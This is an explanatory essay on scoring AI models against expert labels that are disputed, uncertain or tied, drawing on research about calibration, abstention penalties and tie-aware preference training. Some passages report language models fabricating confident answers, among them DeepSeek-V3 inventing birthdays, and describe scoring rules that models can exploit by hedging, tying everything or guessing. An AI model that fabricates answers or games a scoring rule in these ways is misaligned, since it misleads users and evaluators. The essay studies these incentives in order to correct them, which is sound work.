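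With only four networks per task, some of these changes in rank may reflect small differences. The soft AUROC is quick to calculate without any sampling, but it is a single number that treats the doctors' vote shares as the true probabilities, so an evaluator still has to resample the annotations or the plausibilities to get a range.

### When a model's confidence looks right

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it is right in 90 percent of the cases where it is 90 percent confident. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Developers often reduce it with *temperature scaling*, which divides the network's raw scores by a number T before converting them to probabilities. The model becomes less confident when T is above 1 and more confident when T is below 1.

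Developers usually choose T with majority-vote labels. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows why this can make calibration worse. The researchers built an artificial dataset with two clear groups and one ambiguous group, in which annotators would choose one label 70 percent of the time and another 30 percent. The majority vote in the ambiguous group always produces the first label, so a model that chooses it appears to be right every time, and temperature scaling raises the model's confidence. The researchers then measured calibration error against both the majority labels and labels drawn at random from the annotators' distribution.

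| Method | Error against majority labels | Error against sampled labels |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 3.25% | 6.26% |
| Temperature scaling | 1.11% | 9.64% |
| Platt scaling | 0.68% | 9.70% |
| Histogram binning | 1.32% | 9.65% |

All three standard methods made the model look better calibrated while moving its confidence further from the annotators' distribution. A more flexible method would not help, because the problem is in the labels.

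The remedy is to choose the adjustment using the annotators' distribution. On four benchmarks, the best version reduced the error against sampled labels by 55 to 87 percent compared with ordinary temperature scaling. Two benchmarks used real annotations, but the two medical ones used artificial annotations based on how clinicians tend to confuse skin conditions, so the evidence for medicine is less direct.

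Tao and colleagues also found that one randomly chosen annotation per case worked as well as the full distribution. This makes sense because, over many cases like those in the ambiguous group, about 70 percent of single annotations will have the first label. A majority vote raises that share to 100 percent, so collecting several opinions and voting can be worse for calibration than collecting one.

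The same problem affects *conformal prediction*, a method that gives a set of possible answers and guarantees that the set contains the true one with a chosen probability. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (Stutz, Roy and colleagues, 2023) addresses cases where experts disagree about the labels used to set the size of these sets. With majority labels, the guarantee covers only the majority's answer. Tao and colleagues report that, on the dermatology data, the sets fell short of the promised coverage by up to 10 percent when judged against the experts' full range of opinions.

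Both approaches treat a label drawn from the experts' answers as possibly correct. When the experts in the minority are mistaken, both approaches therefore favour underconfident systems, as soft metrics do.

### Comparing two systems on the same truths

A wide range may seem useless for choosing between systems. Suppose model A gets 60 of the 70 settled items right, model B gets 55, and another 30 items are still open. Their ranges are 60 to 90 percent and 55 to 85 percent, which overlap almost completely.

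But the extremes of the two ranges can't always occur together, because both models are scored against the same correct answers. If A and B give the same answer on 26 of the 30 open items, those items add the same amount to both scores, whatever the correct answers are. The other four can change the difference by at most four points, so A is ahead by between one and nine points. The evaluator can be sure that A is better on this test without knowing either model's exact accuracy.

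The same reasoning applies to sampled truths. Suppose that, on 100 cases with two-to-one votes and γ = 1, one model always follows the majority and another does so on 90 cases. Their average scores are 69 and 65 percent, and each varies by about nine points in either direction across samples. But when the evaluator scores both models against the same sampled truths, the first is ahead in 83 percent of samples and behind in only 6 percent.

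Anyone can try this on the dermatology data. Google DeepMind has published the expert annotations and four classifiers' predictions for 1,947 cases, along with code, in *Evaluation and calibration with uncertain ground truth*.

Pairing removes only the uncertainty that affects both systems equally. It doesn't determine γ, and models X and Y changed places even though both were scored against the same sampled truths. An evaluator should therefore repeat the paired comparison for every plausible value of γ. If the order changes, as it does for X and Y, the existing annotations aren't enough to rank the systems. Extra expert time is then best used on the cases where the systems give different answers, which for X and Y are only 25 of the 100.

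## Does an unresolved judgment mean equality, ignorance, disagreement or error?

An evaluator who chooses a scoring rule assumes something about why the experts left a question open. If a translator rates two translations as equal because they are equally good, a metric that ranks one above the other is wrong, but if the translator was careless, the metric may be right.

| What the open question reflects | What this implies for a model that answers it | Rule that follows |
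|---|---|---|
| Equality, including a hard polytomy | It is wrong | Give credit for ties, or charge the full price for a refinement |
| Ignorance | It may be right, but nobody can tell | Charge nothing, charge the chance of guessing wrong, or report a range |
| Disagreement | It matches some experts and not others | Score against soft labels or response sets |
| Error | It is right or wrong, as on any other item | Correct the reference first |

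One dataset can contain equality, ignorance, disagreement and error, so a rule that suits most items may be wrong for the rest. Plank, for example, assumes that people who label data usually give their best judgment. An evaluator can test that assumption only by collecting more than one answer per person.

### Asking the same expert again

If an expert answers the same question differently a month later, at least one of the answers was not a firm view. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) argue in *Consistency is Key* that researchers should measure how much annotators agree with themselves as well as with each other.

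Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, use such repeats to estimate each rater's *primary label*. This is the answer the rater would give most often after judging the same item attentively many times, with no memory of earlier attempts. Let f be the probability that a rater gives some other answer. On a yes-or-no question, two answers from the same rater then differ with probability

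r = 2f(1 − f).

The evaluator measures r and solves for f. If a share p of the votes is "yes", some of those votes come from people who would normally say "no", and the reverse. Correcting for both gives the share of raters whose primary label is "yes":

p* = (p − f) / (1 − 2f).

The same six-to-four vote can therefore mean very different things.

| How often raters contradict themselves (r) | Chance of an untypical answer (f) | Share whose primary label is "yes" |
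|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 60% |
| 29% | 0.18 | 65% |
| 42% | 0.30 | 75% |
| 48% | 0.40 | 100% |

In the last row everyone holds the same view, so the split is entirely noise. The second row comes from real data on 1.8 million online comments that people rated as toxic or not, with about 100,000 repeat ratings. On comments with about this split, raters contradicted themselves 29 percent of the time, so most of the disagreement was stable.

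Gordon and colleagues then scored models against every rater's primary label instead of the majority vote, which lowered a popular toxicity model's AUROC from 0.973 to 0.726. A program that always gave the majority answer would have scored 0.734, so most of the model's shortfall came from disagreement among the raters. The next table shows how such a program scores on five tasks, before and after the correction for unstable votes.

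| Task | All votes | Primary labels |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments (AUROC) | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Credibility of articles (accuracy) | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Adult content on web pages (accuracy) | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Meaning of a word in context (accuracy) | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Everyday photographs (accuracy) | 90.1% | 91.1% |

On adult content, the correction changes almost nothing, which suggests that the raters really have different standards. The large change for credibility is less reliable because that dataset had no repeat ratings, so the team estimated f from patterns in the annotators' other answers. On adult content, where they could try both methods, they got an f of 0.23 from the patterns and 0.05 from repeat ratings.

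The team checked the method on 2,662 cases in which a rater had judged the same comment at least three times. The correction closed 27 percent of the gap between the uncorrected accuracy and the accuracy measured against each rater's most frequent answer. For AUROC, it closed 36 percent of the gap.

Repeating a question can't reveal a mistake that a rater makes every time, such as a radiologist overlooking the same fracture twice. Inconsistency doesn't prove carelessness either, because a rater who finds both answers reasonable may alternate between them. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives a model no credit for giving the rater's second choice, even if the rater would accept it.

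Some parts of a judgment can be more stable than others. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven functions, such as "exchange" or "return". The expert annotated each myth three times, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Cohen's kappa between passes, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.47 to 0.73 for the boundaries but only 0.17 to 0.29 for the functions. In two of the myths, the expert often began the same function one step earlier or later than before, so some of the apparent changes of mind were about where a function starts. The study had only one reader, who had also designed the labels, and other readers may behave differently.

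Rescoring disputed items needs particular care. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rescored a set of texts that included their largest disagreements. The correlation between their scores rose from −0.09 to 0.68, and each annotator's new scores agreed more with the other's new scores than with their own first ones. Much of the first disagreement was evidently unstable. But some of the rise was inevitable, because choosing texts with large disagreements also selects odd scores that are unlikely to recur. A fair sample therefore also includes items on which the experts agreed.

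### Votes that are out of character

Even without repeat ratings, an evaluator can compare each vote with the annotator's usual behaviour. Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) built a metric on this idea in *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse*. Five annotators had judged whether each of 1,482 tweets contained an *enthymeme*, an argument with an unstated premise or conclusion. In one tweet, the writer refuses a Covid vaccine because they want to be able to have babies, but doesn't state the premise that the vaccine causes infertility.

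The metric uses two numbers for every vote:

- the model's *surprise*, |v − q|, where v is 1 for a "yes" vote and 0 for a "no", and q is the model's probability of "yes";
- the vote's *deviation*, which is 1 minus the share of the time that this annotator votes this way when the other four are split as they are here.

The score is the rank correlation between surprise and deviation over all the votes. Suppose four annotators vote "no" and the fifth votes "yes". The deviation is about 0.99 if the fifth is the annotator who most rarely opposed a unanimous group (1.4 percent of the time), and about 0.84 if it is the one who did so most often (16.5 percent). The model's prediction doesn't depend on who voted, so if it gives "yes" a probability of 0.1, the surprise is 0.9 in both cases.

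A model trained to predict the number of "yes" votes scored 0.24, compared with 0.21 for one trained on the share of votes and 0.11 for one trained on the majority. The first two were almost equally good at predicting the majority answer, so the metric can show a difference that ordinary scoring misses. But a dissenting vote usually has a high deviation no matter who casts it, so a model can also score well just by predicting clear majorities.

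Pastor and Oostdijk warn that an unusual vote is not necessarily a mistake. Someone who usually agrees with the others may dissent once because they noticed something the others missed, while someone who often dissents may be routinely careless. Unusual votes are worth a second look, but an evaluator shouldn't delete them just because they are unusual.

### Adding raters or information

More raters can show whether a split is an accident of a small panel. The ChaosNLI project collected 100 judgments on each of about 3,000 sentence inference items, and the variation persisted on most of them. Bad luck in choosing the panel can't explain those lasting splits, but missing evidence, different standards or a common mistake could.

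Knowing who the annotators are can help distinguish disagreement from error. *NUTMEG* (2025) describes a statistical model that, like Dawid and Skene's, estimates each annotator's competence, but allows each group of annotators to have its own correct answer. The model could treat "derogatory" as correct for Dutch readers of the "Cheesehead" sentence and incorrect for Americans. The evaluator must know each annotator's group and choose groups that matter for the question. With only one Dutch annotator, the model would have little basis for distinguishing a Dutch reading from that person's mistake.

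New information is a more direct test of ignorance. If linguists recorded Sawi verbs and then agreed on where the language belongs, the missing data would explain why its classification had been unresolved. If experts come to agree after looking again at the same evidence, as the radiologists often did with fractures, at least one of them had probably made a mistake. An evaluator can distinguish ignorance from error by giving new evidence to a random half of the experts and asking the other half to look again without it.

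Continued disagreement is harder to interpret, because the experts may still lack the relevant fact. Clearer instructions don't always resolve it. Gordon and colleagues cite a study in which giving annotators a definition of hate speech did little to improve their agreement. Either the annotators had different standards or the definition was too vague to change their answers.

### Asking for reasons

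A tie with the note "no data on the verbs" needs little further investigation. Reasons can also show that people who seem to disagree are answering different questions. In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) had people judge 122 inference items and explain each answer as they gave it. They often disagreed because they were judging the truth of different parts of the text. In about 13 percent of the data, people gave the same answer for different reasons.

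*Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) sorts explanations from this and a similar dataset into types of reasoning. Annotators who reasoned the same way usually chose the same answer, which suggests that much of the disagreement has an understandable cause. But a careless annotator can write a plausible explanation, and an explanation doesn't show whether its author would still defend it later.

### Checking one another's reasons

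*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) checked for errors in the inference data that the LeWiDi contest later used. Four annotators had answered 500 items from ChaosNLI and explained each answer. At least a month later, the same four saw all 1,933 explanations without names, including their own, and decided whether each one made sense for its answer. An answer counted as an error if every annotator who had given it rejected their own explanation for it.

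For one item, four annotators judged whether a statement that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each implies that they can cost as much as $5. One said yes, one said the text contradicts it, and two said the text doesn't settle the matter. In the second round, all four rejected the explanation for "yes", including the annotator who wrote it. The annotator who answered "contradicts" also rejected their own explanation, although two of the other three accepted it. Under the rule, both answers were errors.

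| Answers kept | Total | Average per item | Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All first answers | 878 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Those with an explanation its author still accepts | 749 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Those with an explanation most colleagues accept | 642 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

About 15 percent of the answers were errors by the standard of the people who gave them, yet many items still had more than one valid answer. This is good evidence that error and legitimate variation occur together, and that a second round can separate much of the error from the variation. The rise in agreement is weaker evidence, because removing answers that colleagues reject leaves answers that people agree on.

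An author's later view of their own judgment is also an imperfect test of error. People may stand by a mistake, or abandon a reasonable answer after reading three colleagues' arguments against it. Relying on the colleagues' view instead can remove a minority reading that its author has good reason to defend.

Each annotator spent 26 hours on the first round and about 15 more on checking. Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested whether methods that took less annotator time could find the same errors, using the 100 answers that each method ranked as most suspicious.

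| Method | Errors among its 100 picks |
|---|---|
| Random choice | about 15 |
| Fewest votes from 100 crowd workers | 35 |
| Fewest votes from the four annotators | 42 |
| GPT-4, after reading the explanations | 46 |
| Fewest approvals from colleagues | 47 |

A hundred extra raters were less useful for finding errors than four annotators checking reasons, although the comparison favours the annotators because the errors were defined as answers they themselves later rejected. Models newer than GPT-4 may do better. Even with the best method, more than half of the answers flagged as errors were still defended by an annotator who had given them, so deleting flagged answers automatically would remove valid ones.

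Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, used the same data to test whether the annotators shared one standard. If they did, most of the variation in whether judges accept an explanation should come from the items, because hard items are hard for everyone. If they had different standards, more should come from the writers and from particular pairs of writer and judge. The estimated variances were 1.16 for judges, 0.94 for items, 0.23 for pairs and 0.02 for writers.

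Chew and colleagues conclude that individual standards describe the data better, but these variances only partly support that. In the ideal case the paper describes, the writer and pair effects would be much larger than the item effect, but here they were much smaller. The large judge effect may mean only that some people are stricter, and it is a rough estimate because there were only four annotators. A more persuasive result is that annotators tended to stand by answers that others disputed. On ambiguous items, the odds that an annotator would depart from the consensus were nine times as high, but the odds that annotators would later reject their own answer were about a third lower.

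### Choosing items for expert review

When a language model is used as a judge, its verdict may be uncertain because experts would disagree or because the model can't predict what they would say. More expert labels can reduce only the second kind of uncertainty.

Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, separates the two. The judge predicts how experts' answers would be distributed, and a statistical model estimates how many real labels that prediction is worth. Call this number λ. If the judge gives answer c a probability q(c), and n(c) experts have already chosen it, the combined evidence for c is

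λ × q(c) + n(c).

These values are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, from which the evaluator can calculate

total uncertainty = expected disagreement among experts + the judge's ignorance.

Suppose a judge predicts an even split on two yes-or-no items, and each prediction counts as much as five expert labels. The first item has no expert labels, and the second has ten, split five to five. Total uncertainty, measured as entropy, is 0.69 for both. But the part due to ignorance is 0.09 for the first item and 0.03 for the second, so an expert's time is better used on the first.

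Lail tested this on 500 imaginary three-sided dice with known biases. The judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, saw only a description of each die, which ranged from uninformative to precise. The estimate of ignorance had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the judge's true error and only 0.08 with the true disagreement, so the method largely separated the two. The judge's stated confidence was useless for this purpose, averaging 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information and 15 when it was nearly complete.

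The second test used 3,113 ChaosNLI items, with up to ten labels visible for each. When experts could review a tenth of the items, choosing those with the most estimated ignorance removed 83 percent more error than choosing those with the most total uncertainty. But choosing the items with the fewest visible labels did about as well, removing 14.3 units of error compared with 15.0 for estimated ignorance. The judge was about equally unfamiliar with all the items, so the estimate of ignorance depended mainly on the number of labels. Choosing by label count is the sensible option until someone tests the method on items that vary more in how familiar they are to the judge.

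When each expert gives only one answer, the split also counts both careless slips and considered differences as disagreement. Lail notes that such data can't separate the two.

### What to record when experts judge

It is best to ask experts why they left a question open as soon as they do so. The form could offer separate options for "these are equal", "the evidence is insufficient", "more than one answer is reasonable" and "the question is unclear", with a line for what is missing. Glottolog's explanations for Sawi and Adamawa Fali are useful because they record this kind of information. Weber-Genzel and colleagues let annotators answer "I don't know", but left those 331 answers out of the second round, so the checks don't show why annotators gave them.

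A form won't catch errors, because people rarely know when they are making one. The evaluator should therefore also have the experts judge a random sample of settled and open items again some weeks later, without showing them their first answers. A small sample can be enough. For the comments that 60 percent of raters called toxic, 200 repeats would put the share with a primary label of "toxic" between about 64 and 69 percent, assuming the 60 percent is exact. Chew and colleagues also recommend repeated judgments and expect the extra cost to be modest.

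Neither record will reveal a mistake that all the experts share, so the evaluator also needs some items with answers from an independent source, such as a biopsy for a suspected melanoma.

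## How the scoring rule changes what a model is rewarded for

Developers use scores to choose between models and often to train them, so a scoring rule affects how later models behave. Even an evaluator who knows why the experts left a question open still has to check what behavior the rule rewards.

Suppose an expert ranks four answers, with A best, B and C tied, and D worst. This settles five of the six pairs and leaves the order of B and C open. The table shows the scores for four possible outputs. The first two scores are shares of the five settled pairs, and lower is better for every score except the last.

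| Output | Contradictions | Settled pairs missed | Distance, p = 1/2 | Accuracy with ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement: A, B, C, D | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| Exact copy of the reference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Everything tied | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.17 |
| A, C, D, B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.67 |

Like the original GQD, the contradiction score counts only the settled pairs that an output reverses. The first three outputs reverse none, so they tie for first place. The fourth reverses one by putting D above B, so it ranks last, even though it gets four of the five settled pairs right and the output that ties everything gets none right.

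The second score also counts a settled pair as missed if the output ties it, so the all-tied output drops from joint first to last. It still gives the refinement and the copy the same score, because it doesn't count the comparison between B and C.

The distance adds half a point for each pair that only the expert or only the output ranks. The refinement has one such pair, for a distance of 0.5, and the all-tied output has five, for a distance of 2.5. The last output has a distance of 1.5, with 1 point for its contradiction and 0.5 for ranking C above B. Accuracy with ties puts the outputs in the same order, but it penalizes ranking a tied pair as much as reversing a settled one.

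Now suppose that new evidence shows B to be better than C, so that all six pairs are settled.

| Output | Contradictions | Settled pairs missed | Distance, p = 1/2 | Accuracy with ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Copy of the old reference | 0 | 0.17 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| Everything tied | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| A, C, D, B | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2 | 0.67 |

The refinement and the copy swap ranks on distance and on accuracy with ties. The refinement also moves ahead on missed pairs. The first three outputs still get a perfect contradiction score.

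If C had turned out to be better, the refinement's distance would have been 1 and the copy's 0.5. Each output's distance averages 0.5 over the two possibilities. When B and C were tied in the reference, the refinement's distance was also 0.5, but the copy's was 0. *Bayesian inference of a new Mallows model for characterising symptom sequences* (2023), which studies the order of symptoms in a form of dementia, follows Fagin and colleagues in calling one half a "neutral penalty score". The penalty isn't neutral between these two outputs, because it favours the copy when the reference is tied, which is fair only if B and C really are equal.

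### What each rule encourages

Suppose a model compares two answers, X and Y, and estimates a 40 percent chance that the expert prefers X, a 25 percent chance that the expert prefers Y, and a 35 percent chance of a tie. The table gives the expected result for this pair.

| Rule | Rank X first | Call it a tie | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictions (lower is better) | 0.25 | 0 | Tie |
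| Settled pairs missed (lower is better) | 0.25 | 0.65 | X first |
| Distance, p = 1/2 (lower is better) | 0.43 | 0.33 | Tie |
| Accuracy with ties (higher is better) | 0.40 | 0.35 | X first |

The model's beliefs are the same in every row, but the best output is not.

If the score penalizes only contradictions, a tie never loses points, so the safest output is one that leaves everything unresolved, like the star tree that got a perfect GQD. If the score also penalizes missed pairs but ignores pairs the experts left open, the best strategy is to rank everything, including pairs on which neither the experts nor the model have any evidence. Guesses on the open pairs aren't checked, so wrong ones score the same as right ones.

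In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave dates in January, June and July, but his birthday is in autumn. A reference that recorded only the season would rule out all three answers, but it could not rule out an invented date in autumn.

Human raters may also encourage models to invent details. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), a survey, argues that annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that rewarding length and confidence leads to detailed fabrications. This is plausible, but the survey argues for it without presenting it as an experimental result.

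Accuracy with ties and the distance both reward a model for tying B and C when the experts did, even if the experts tied them only because they couldn't tell the two apart and the model can.

A model can also hedge by tying a pair that it predicts the experts have ranked. If it assigns probability c to the more likely order, its expected penalty is 1 − c for ranking the pair and p for tying it, so hedging helps when c is below 1 − p. At p = 1/2 hedging never helps, because c is always at least 1/2. At p = 0.2 it helps when c is below 0.8. A low penalty meant to protect refinements therefore protects hedging too, unless the evaluator sets separate penalties for pairs that only the experts rank and pairs that only the model ranks.

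### Proper scoring rules

These rules force the model to choose between an order and a tie, which hides how sure it is. An evaluator can ask for probabilities instead, but the score must give the model no reason to overstate or understate them. Under a *proper scoring rule*, a model gets its best expected score by reporting its real probabilities. The rule is *strictly* proper if every other report gives a worse expected score.

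The *Brier score* is a strictly proper rule. For a yes-or-no question, it is (q − o)², where q is the reported probability of "yes" and o is 1 if the answer turns out to be "yes" and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If the model really believes that "yes" has probability r, its expected score is

r(1 − q)² + (1 − r)q² = (q − r)² + r(1 − r).

The last term doesn't depend on the report. The first term is zero when q = r and positive otherwise, so a model scores best by reporting what it believes.

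Changing the score to the absolute difference |q − o| removes this property. The expected score is then r + q(1 − 2r), a straight line in q, so the best report is always 0 or 1. The table shows this for a model that believes "yes" has a probability of 0.7.

| Reported probability | Expected Brier score | Expected plain difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

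Cross-entropy is also strictly proper, but the Manhattan distance, built from plain differences, is not.

A proper scoring rule rewards honest probabilities only about what the reference records. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to a fracture on an X-ray but predicts that only 60 percent of radiologists will report it. The report with the best expected score then depends on where the reference comes from.

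| Reference | Best report |
|---|---|
| One radiologist chosen at random | 0.60 |
| Majority vote of five radiologists | 0.68 |
| A later scan that shows for certain whether the bone is broken | 0.90 |

The first two references reward the model for accurately predicting what radiologists will write down, and only the last rewards it for reporting its estimate of the bone's condition.

If the evaluator drops open questions, every report on them scores the same, so the model has no incentive to give one report over another. Another common choice is to record a tie between B and C as half a win for B. The model then scores best by reporting the chance that B wins plus half the chance of a tie. A model that is certain of a tie and a model that is completely unsure which is better will both report 0.5. Asking for separate probabilities for B, C and a tie distinguishes these cases, provided the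 reference also distinguishes real equality from "I can't tell".

### Why good probabilities can still give bad decisions

Under a proper scoring rule, a model gets its best expected score by reporting honestly. But when two models are both imperfect, the one with the better score won't necessarily lead to better decisions.

Suppose that missing a melanoma is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A biopsy is then worthwhile whenever the chance of melanoma is above 5 percent. Suppose also that one in ten dermatologists shown a photograph diagnoses melanoma, and that the true chance is also 10 percent. Model X reports 4 percent and model Y reports 40 percent. X is much closer to the experts on the Brier score and on every soft metric, but a clinic that follows X sends the patient home without a biopsy. The expected harm of that decision is equal to 1.9 unnecessary biopsies, compared with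 0.9 for following Y.

Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, make the general point that soft metrics test how well a model's probabilities match people's answers, not how good its decisions are. Their alternative gives each item its own cost. When several people have voted, the cost of a wrong answer is the size of

Δ = ln((yes votes + 1) / (no votes + 1)).

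A comment that ten out of ten people call toxic has a cost of 2.40, and one on which they split six to four has a cost of 0.34. An even split has a cost of zero, so there is no penalty for either answer, as in the original GQD. The *normalized excess cost* (NEC) is the total cost of the model's mistakes divided by the total cost of all the items. It equals the ordinary error rate when every item has the same cost.

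If a model gets only one of these two comments wrong, its error rate is 50 percent, whichever one it is. Its NEC is 12 percent if the mistake is on the divided comment and 88 percent if it is on the unanimous one.

Kang and Mussmann tested this on four datasets. For the comments and the turkeys, the costs came from human votes. For blood pressure, the cost was the distance from the hypertension threshold, and for the plants, it was a language model's confidence rating.

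| Task | Model | Error rate | NEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | Word counts | 5.3% | 1.8% |
| Toxic comments | Fine-tuned language model | 4.7% | 1.8% |
| Injured turkeys in photographs | Fine-tuned image model | 4.8% | 2.3% |
| High blood pressure | Decision trees | 21.7% | 14.8% |
| Wild or cultivated plants | Fine-tuned image model | 11.1% | 9.3% |

Most mistakes on the comments were therefore on cases that had divided people. The fine-tuned model made fewer mistakes than the word-count model, but their total penalties were almost the same, so its higher accuracy made little difference by this measure.

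Such cases were unusual. Across the datasets, NEC had a rank correlation of 0.95 to 0.98 with the error rate and about 0.90 with the Brier score, so it mostly changed the size of the scores and rarely changed the order of the methods. The size of the scores also depends on the formula for the costs. When Kang and Mussmann based the costs on entropy, the word-count model's NEC fell from 1.8 to 0.9 percent.

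They also tried to train models to avoid costly mistakes by giving high-cost items more weight, showing them more often, or predicting Δ directly. None of these methods consistently beat ordinary training on the real datasets, so a better evaluation metric is not automatically a better training target. Weighting items by cost reduced NEC by 14.5 percent on the turkey data but raised it by 6.6 percent on the plant data. This weighting helped more reliably on artificial data in which the input almost completely determined the cost.

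The main weakness of vote-based costs is the assumption that people agree more when a case matters more. The melanoma example violates it, because doctors disagree about a case where a mistake could be fatal. Kang and Mussmann allow evaluators to substitute costs from outside the votes, which seems necessary for medicine. They also warn that agreement may be low because a group is poorly represented among the annotators, in which case the metric would give too little weight to mistakes about that group.

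### No credit for "I don't know"

Most benchmarks for language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for *abstention*, meaning a refusal to answer for lack of knowledge. Guessing therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right, as even a random guess does on a multiple-choice test. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) compares four benchmarks and finds that none rewards abstention.

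*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, but its accuracy was slightly lower than o4-mini's.

The usual remedy is a penalty L for each wrong answer. A model with probability r of being right then expects r − L(1 − r) from answering and 0 from abstaining, so it should answer only if

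r > L / (1 + L).

This threshold is 50 percent for a penalty of 1, 75 percent for a penalty of 3 and 90 percent for a penalty of 9. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can adjust to it as a student would in an exam.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* reports a test of four leading models of late 2025 with a simple safeguard. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. The figures below follow from the paper's scores for questions with no stated penalty.

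| Model | Right, without safeguard | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, without safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The safeguard removed many more wrong answers than right ones, but it lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the question stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty. With no penalty, scores improved partly because Kalai and colleagues changed the safeguard to pick the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.

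At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models without the safeguard scored below zero, so a program that always abstained would have beaten them. This isn't a fault in the rule if a wrong answer does that much harm, but it makes the choice of penalty important.

*KARL* (2026) reports that training with one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise improved accuracy but eliminated abstention. When wrong answers scored −1 and abstentions 0, models could start abstaining too often early in training and never recover.

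The training method compares several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a model gives six wrong answers and two abstentions, the abstentions score above average and are reinforced. The method also divides each score's difference from the average by the spread of the group's scores, so these abstentions get the same boost whether they score one point more than a wrong answer or a tenth of a point more. Early in training, most of the groups that affect abstention contain no right answer, so the model learns to abstain before it has learned what it could answer.

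Other results are more encouraging. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining could greatly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave an expression of uncertainty the same full point as a right answer. Qwen3-8B, a small language model that had rarely abstained, then abstained on 55.2 percent of the questions in PopQA, a test of general knowledge, and 27.5 percent in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

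The best strategy under this reward is to always abstain, because an abstention always earns the point and an answer may not. The model didn't learn to do this. *Train for Truth* says this is because training found the smallest change in behaviour that earned the reward, which was to keep the answers the model was confident of and abstain on the rest. The best strategy under a scoring rule shows what behaviour the rule encourages, but a trained model may stop well short of it.

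### Tied pairs in preference training

Developers face the choice between dropping and keeping ties when they train language models on human preferences. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of them marked as preferred. For each pair, it measures how much training has raised the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other one. This is the *margin*, d, and DPO minimizes

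−ln(1 / (1 + e^(−d))).

The DPO loss keeps falling as d grows, so the model learns to prefer whichever answer was labeled better, even if the two are equally good. Developers, including those of Llama 3, commonly avoid this by discarding pairs of similar quality.

In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested the alternatives on translation and summarization. For translation, they had a model translate each sentence 32 times and scored the results with an automatic metric. They treated the best and worst translations as a pair with a clear winner, and the two with the closest scores as a tie.

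Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO made the models worse at both tasks. Chen and colleagues then replaced DPO's formula with those of Rao and Kupper and of Davidson, which assign ties their own probability. Training on a clear pair still raises the margin between the two responses, but training on a tied pair now moves it towards zero. With this change, models trained with the ties included performed about as well as those trained by DPO on clear pairs alone, and stayed closer to their starting model.

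The next table shows how well the trained models' margins distinguished clear pairs from tied ones in new Chinese–English translations. The last column is the standard deviation of the margin on tied pairs, which should be small.

| Training | Clear pairs identified | Tied pairs identified | Spread on tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, ties dropped | 87.1% | 33.1% | 13.2 |
| DPO, ties included | 72.0% | 62.1% | 4.8 |
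| Rao–Kupper version, ties included | 74.5% | 71.7% | 1.3 |

The model trained without ties gave nearly certain preferences between translations of almost equal quality. Dropping ties from training has the same effect as ignoring open pairs in a score, because nothing penalises the model for an unsupported preference. The test somewhat favours the third model, because the test and that model's training use the same formula for ties.

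These ties came from an automatic metric, so they don't show what effect human ties would have. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) found that ignoring ties biases estimates of how strongly people prefer one answer, but it also had no real human data with ties. In *TODO*, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025) used people's votes from a chatbot arena, with ties making up 17 percent of the data. Including the ties lowered ordinary DPO's accuracy at predicting preferences from 77.5 to 76.3 percent but raised the accuracy of their own tie-aware method from 76.8 to 78.5 percent.

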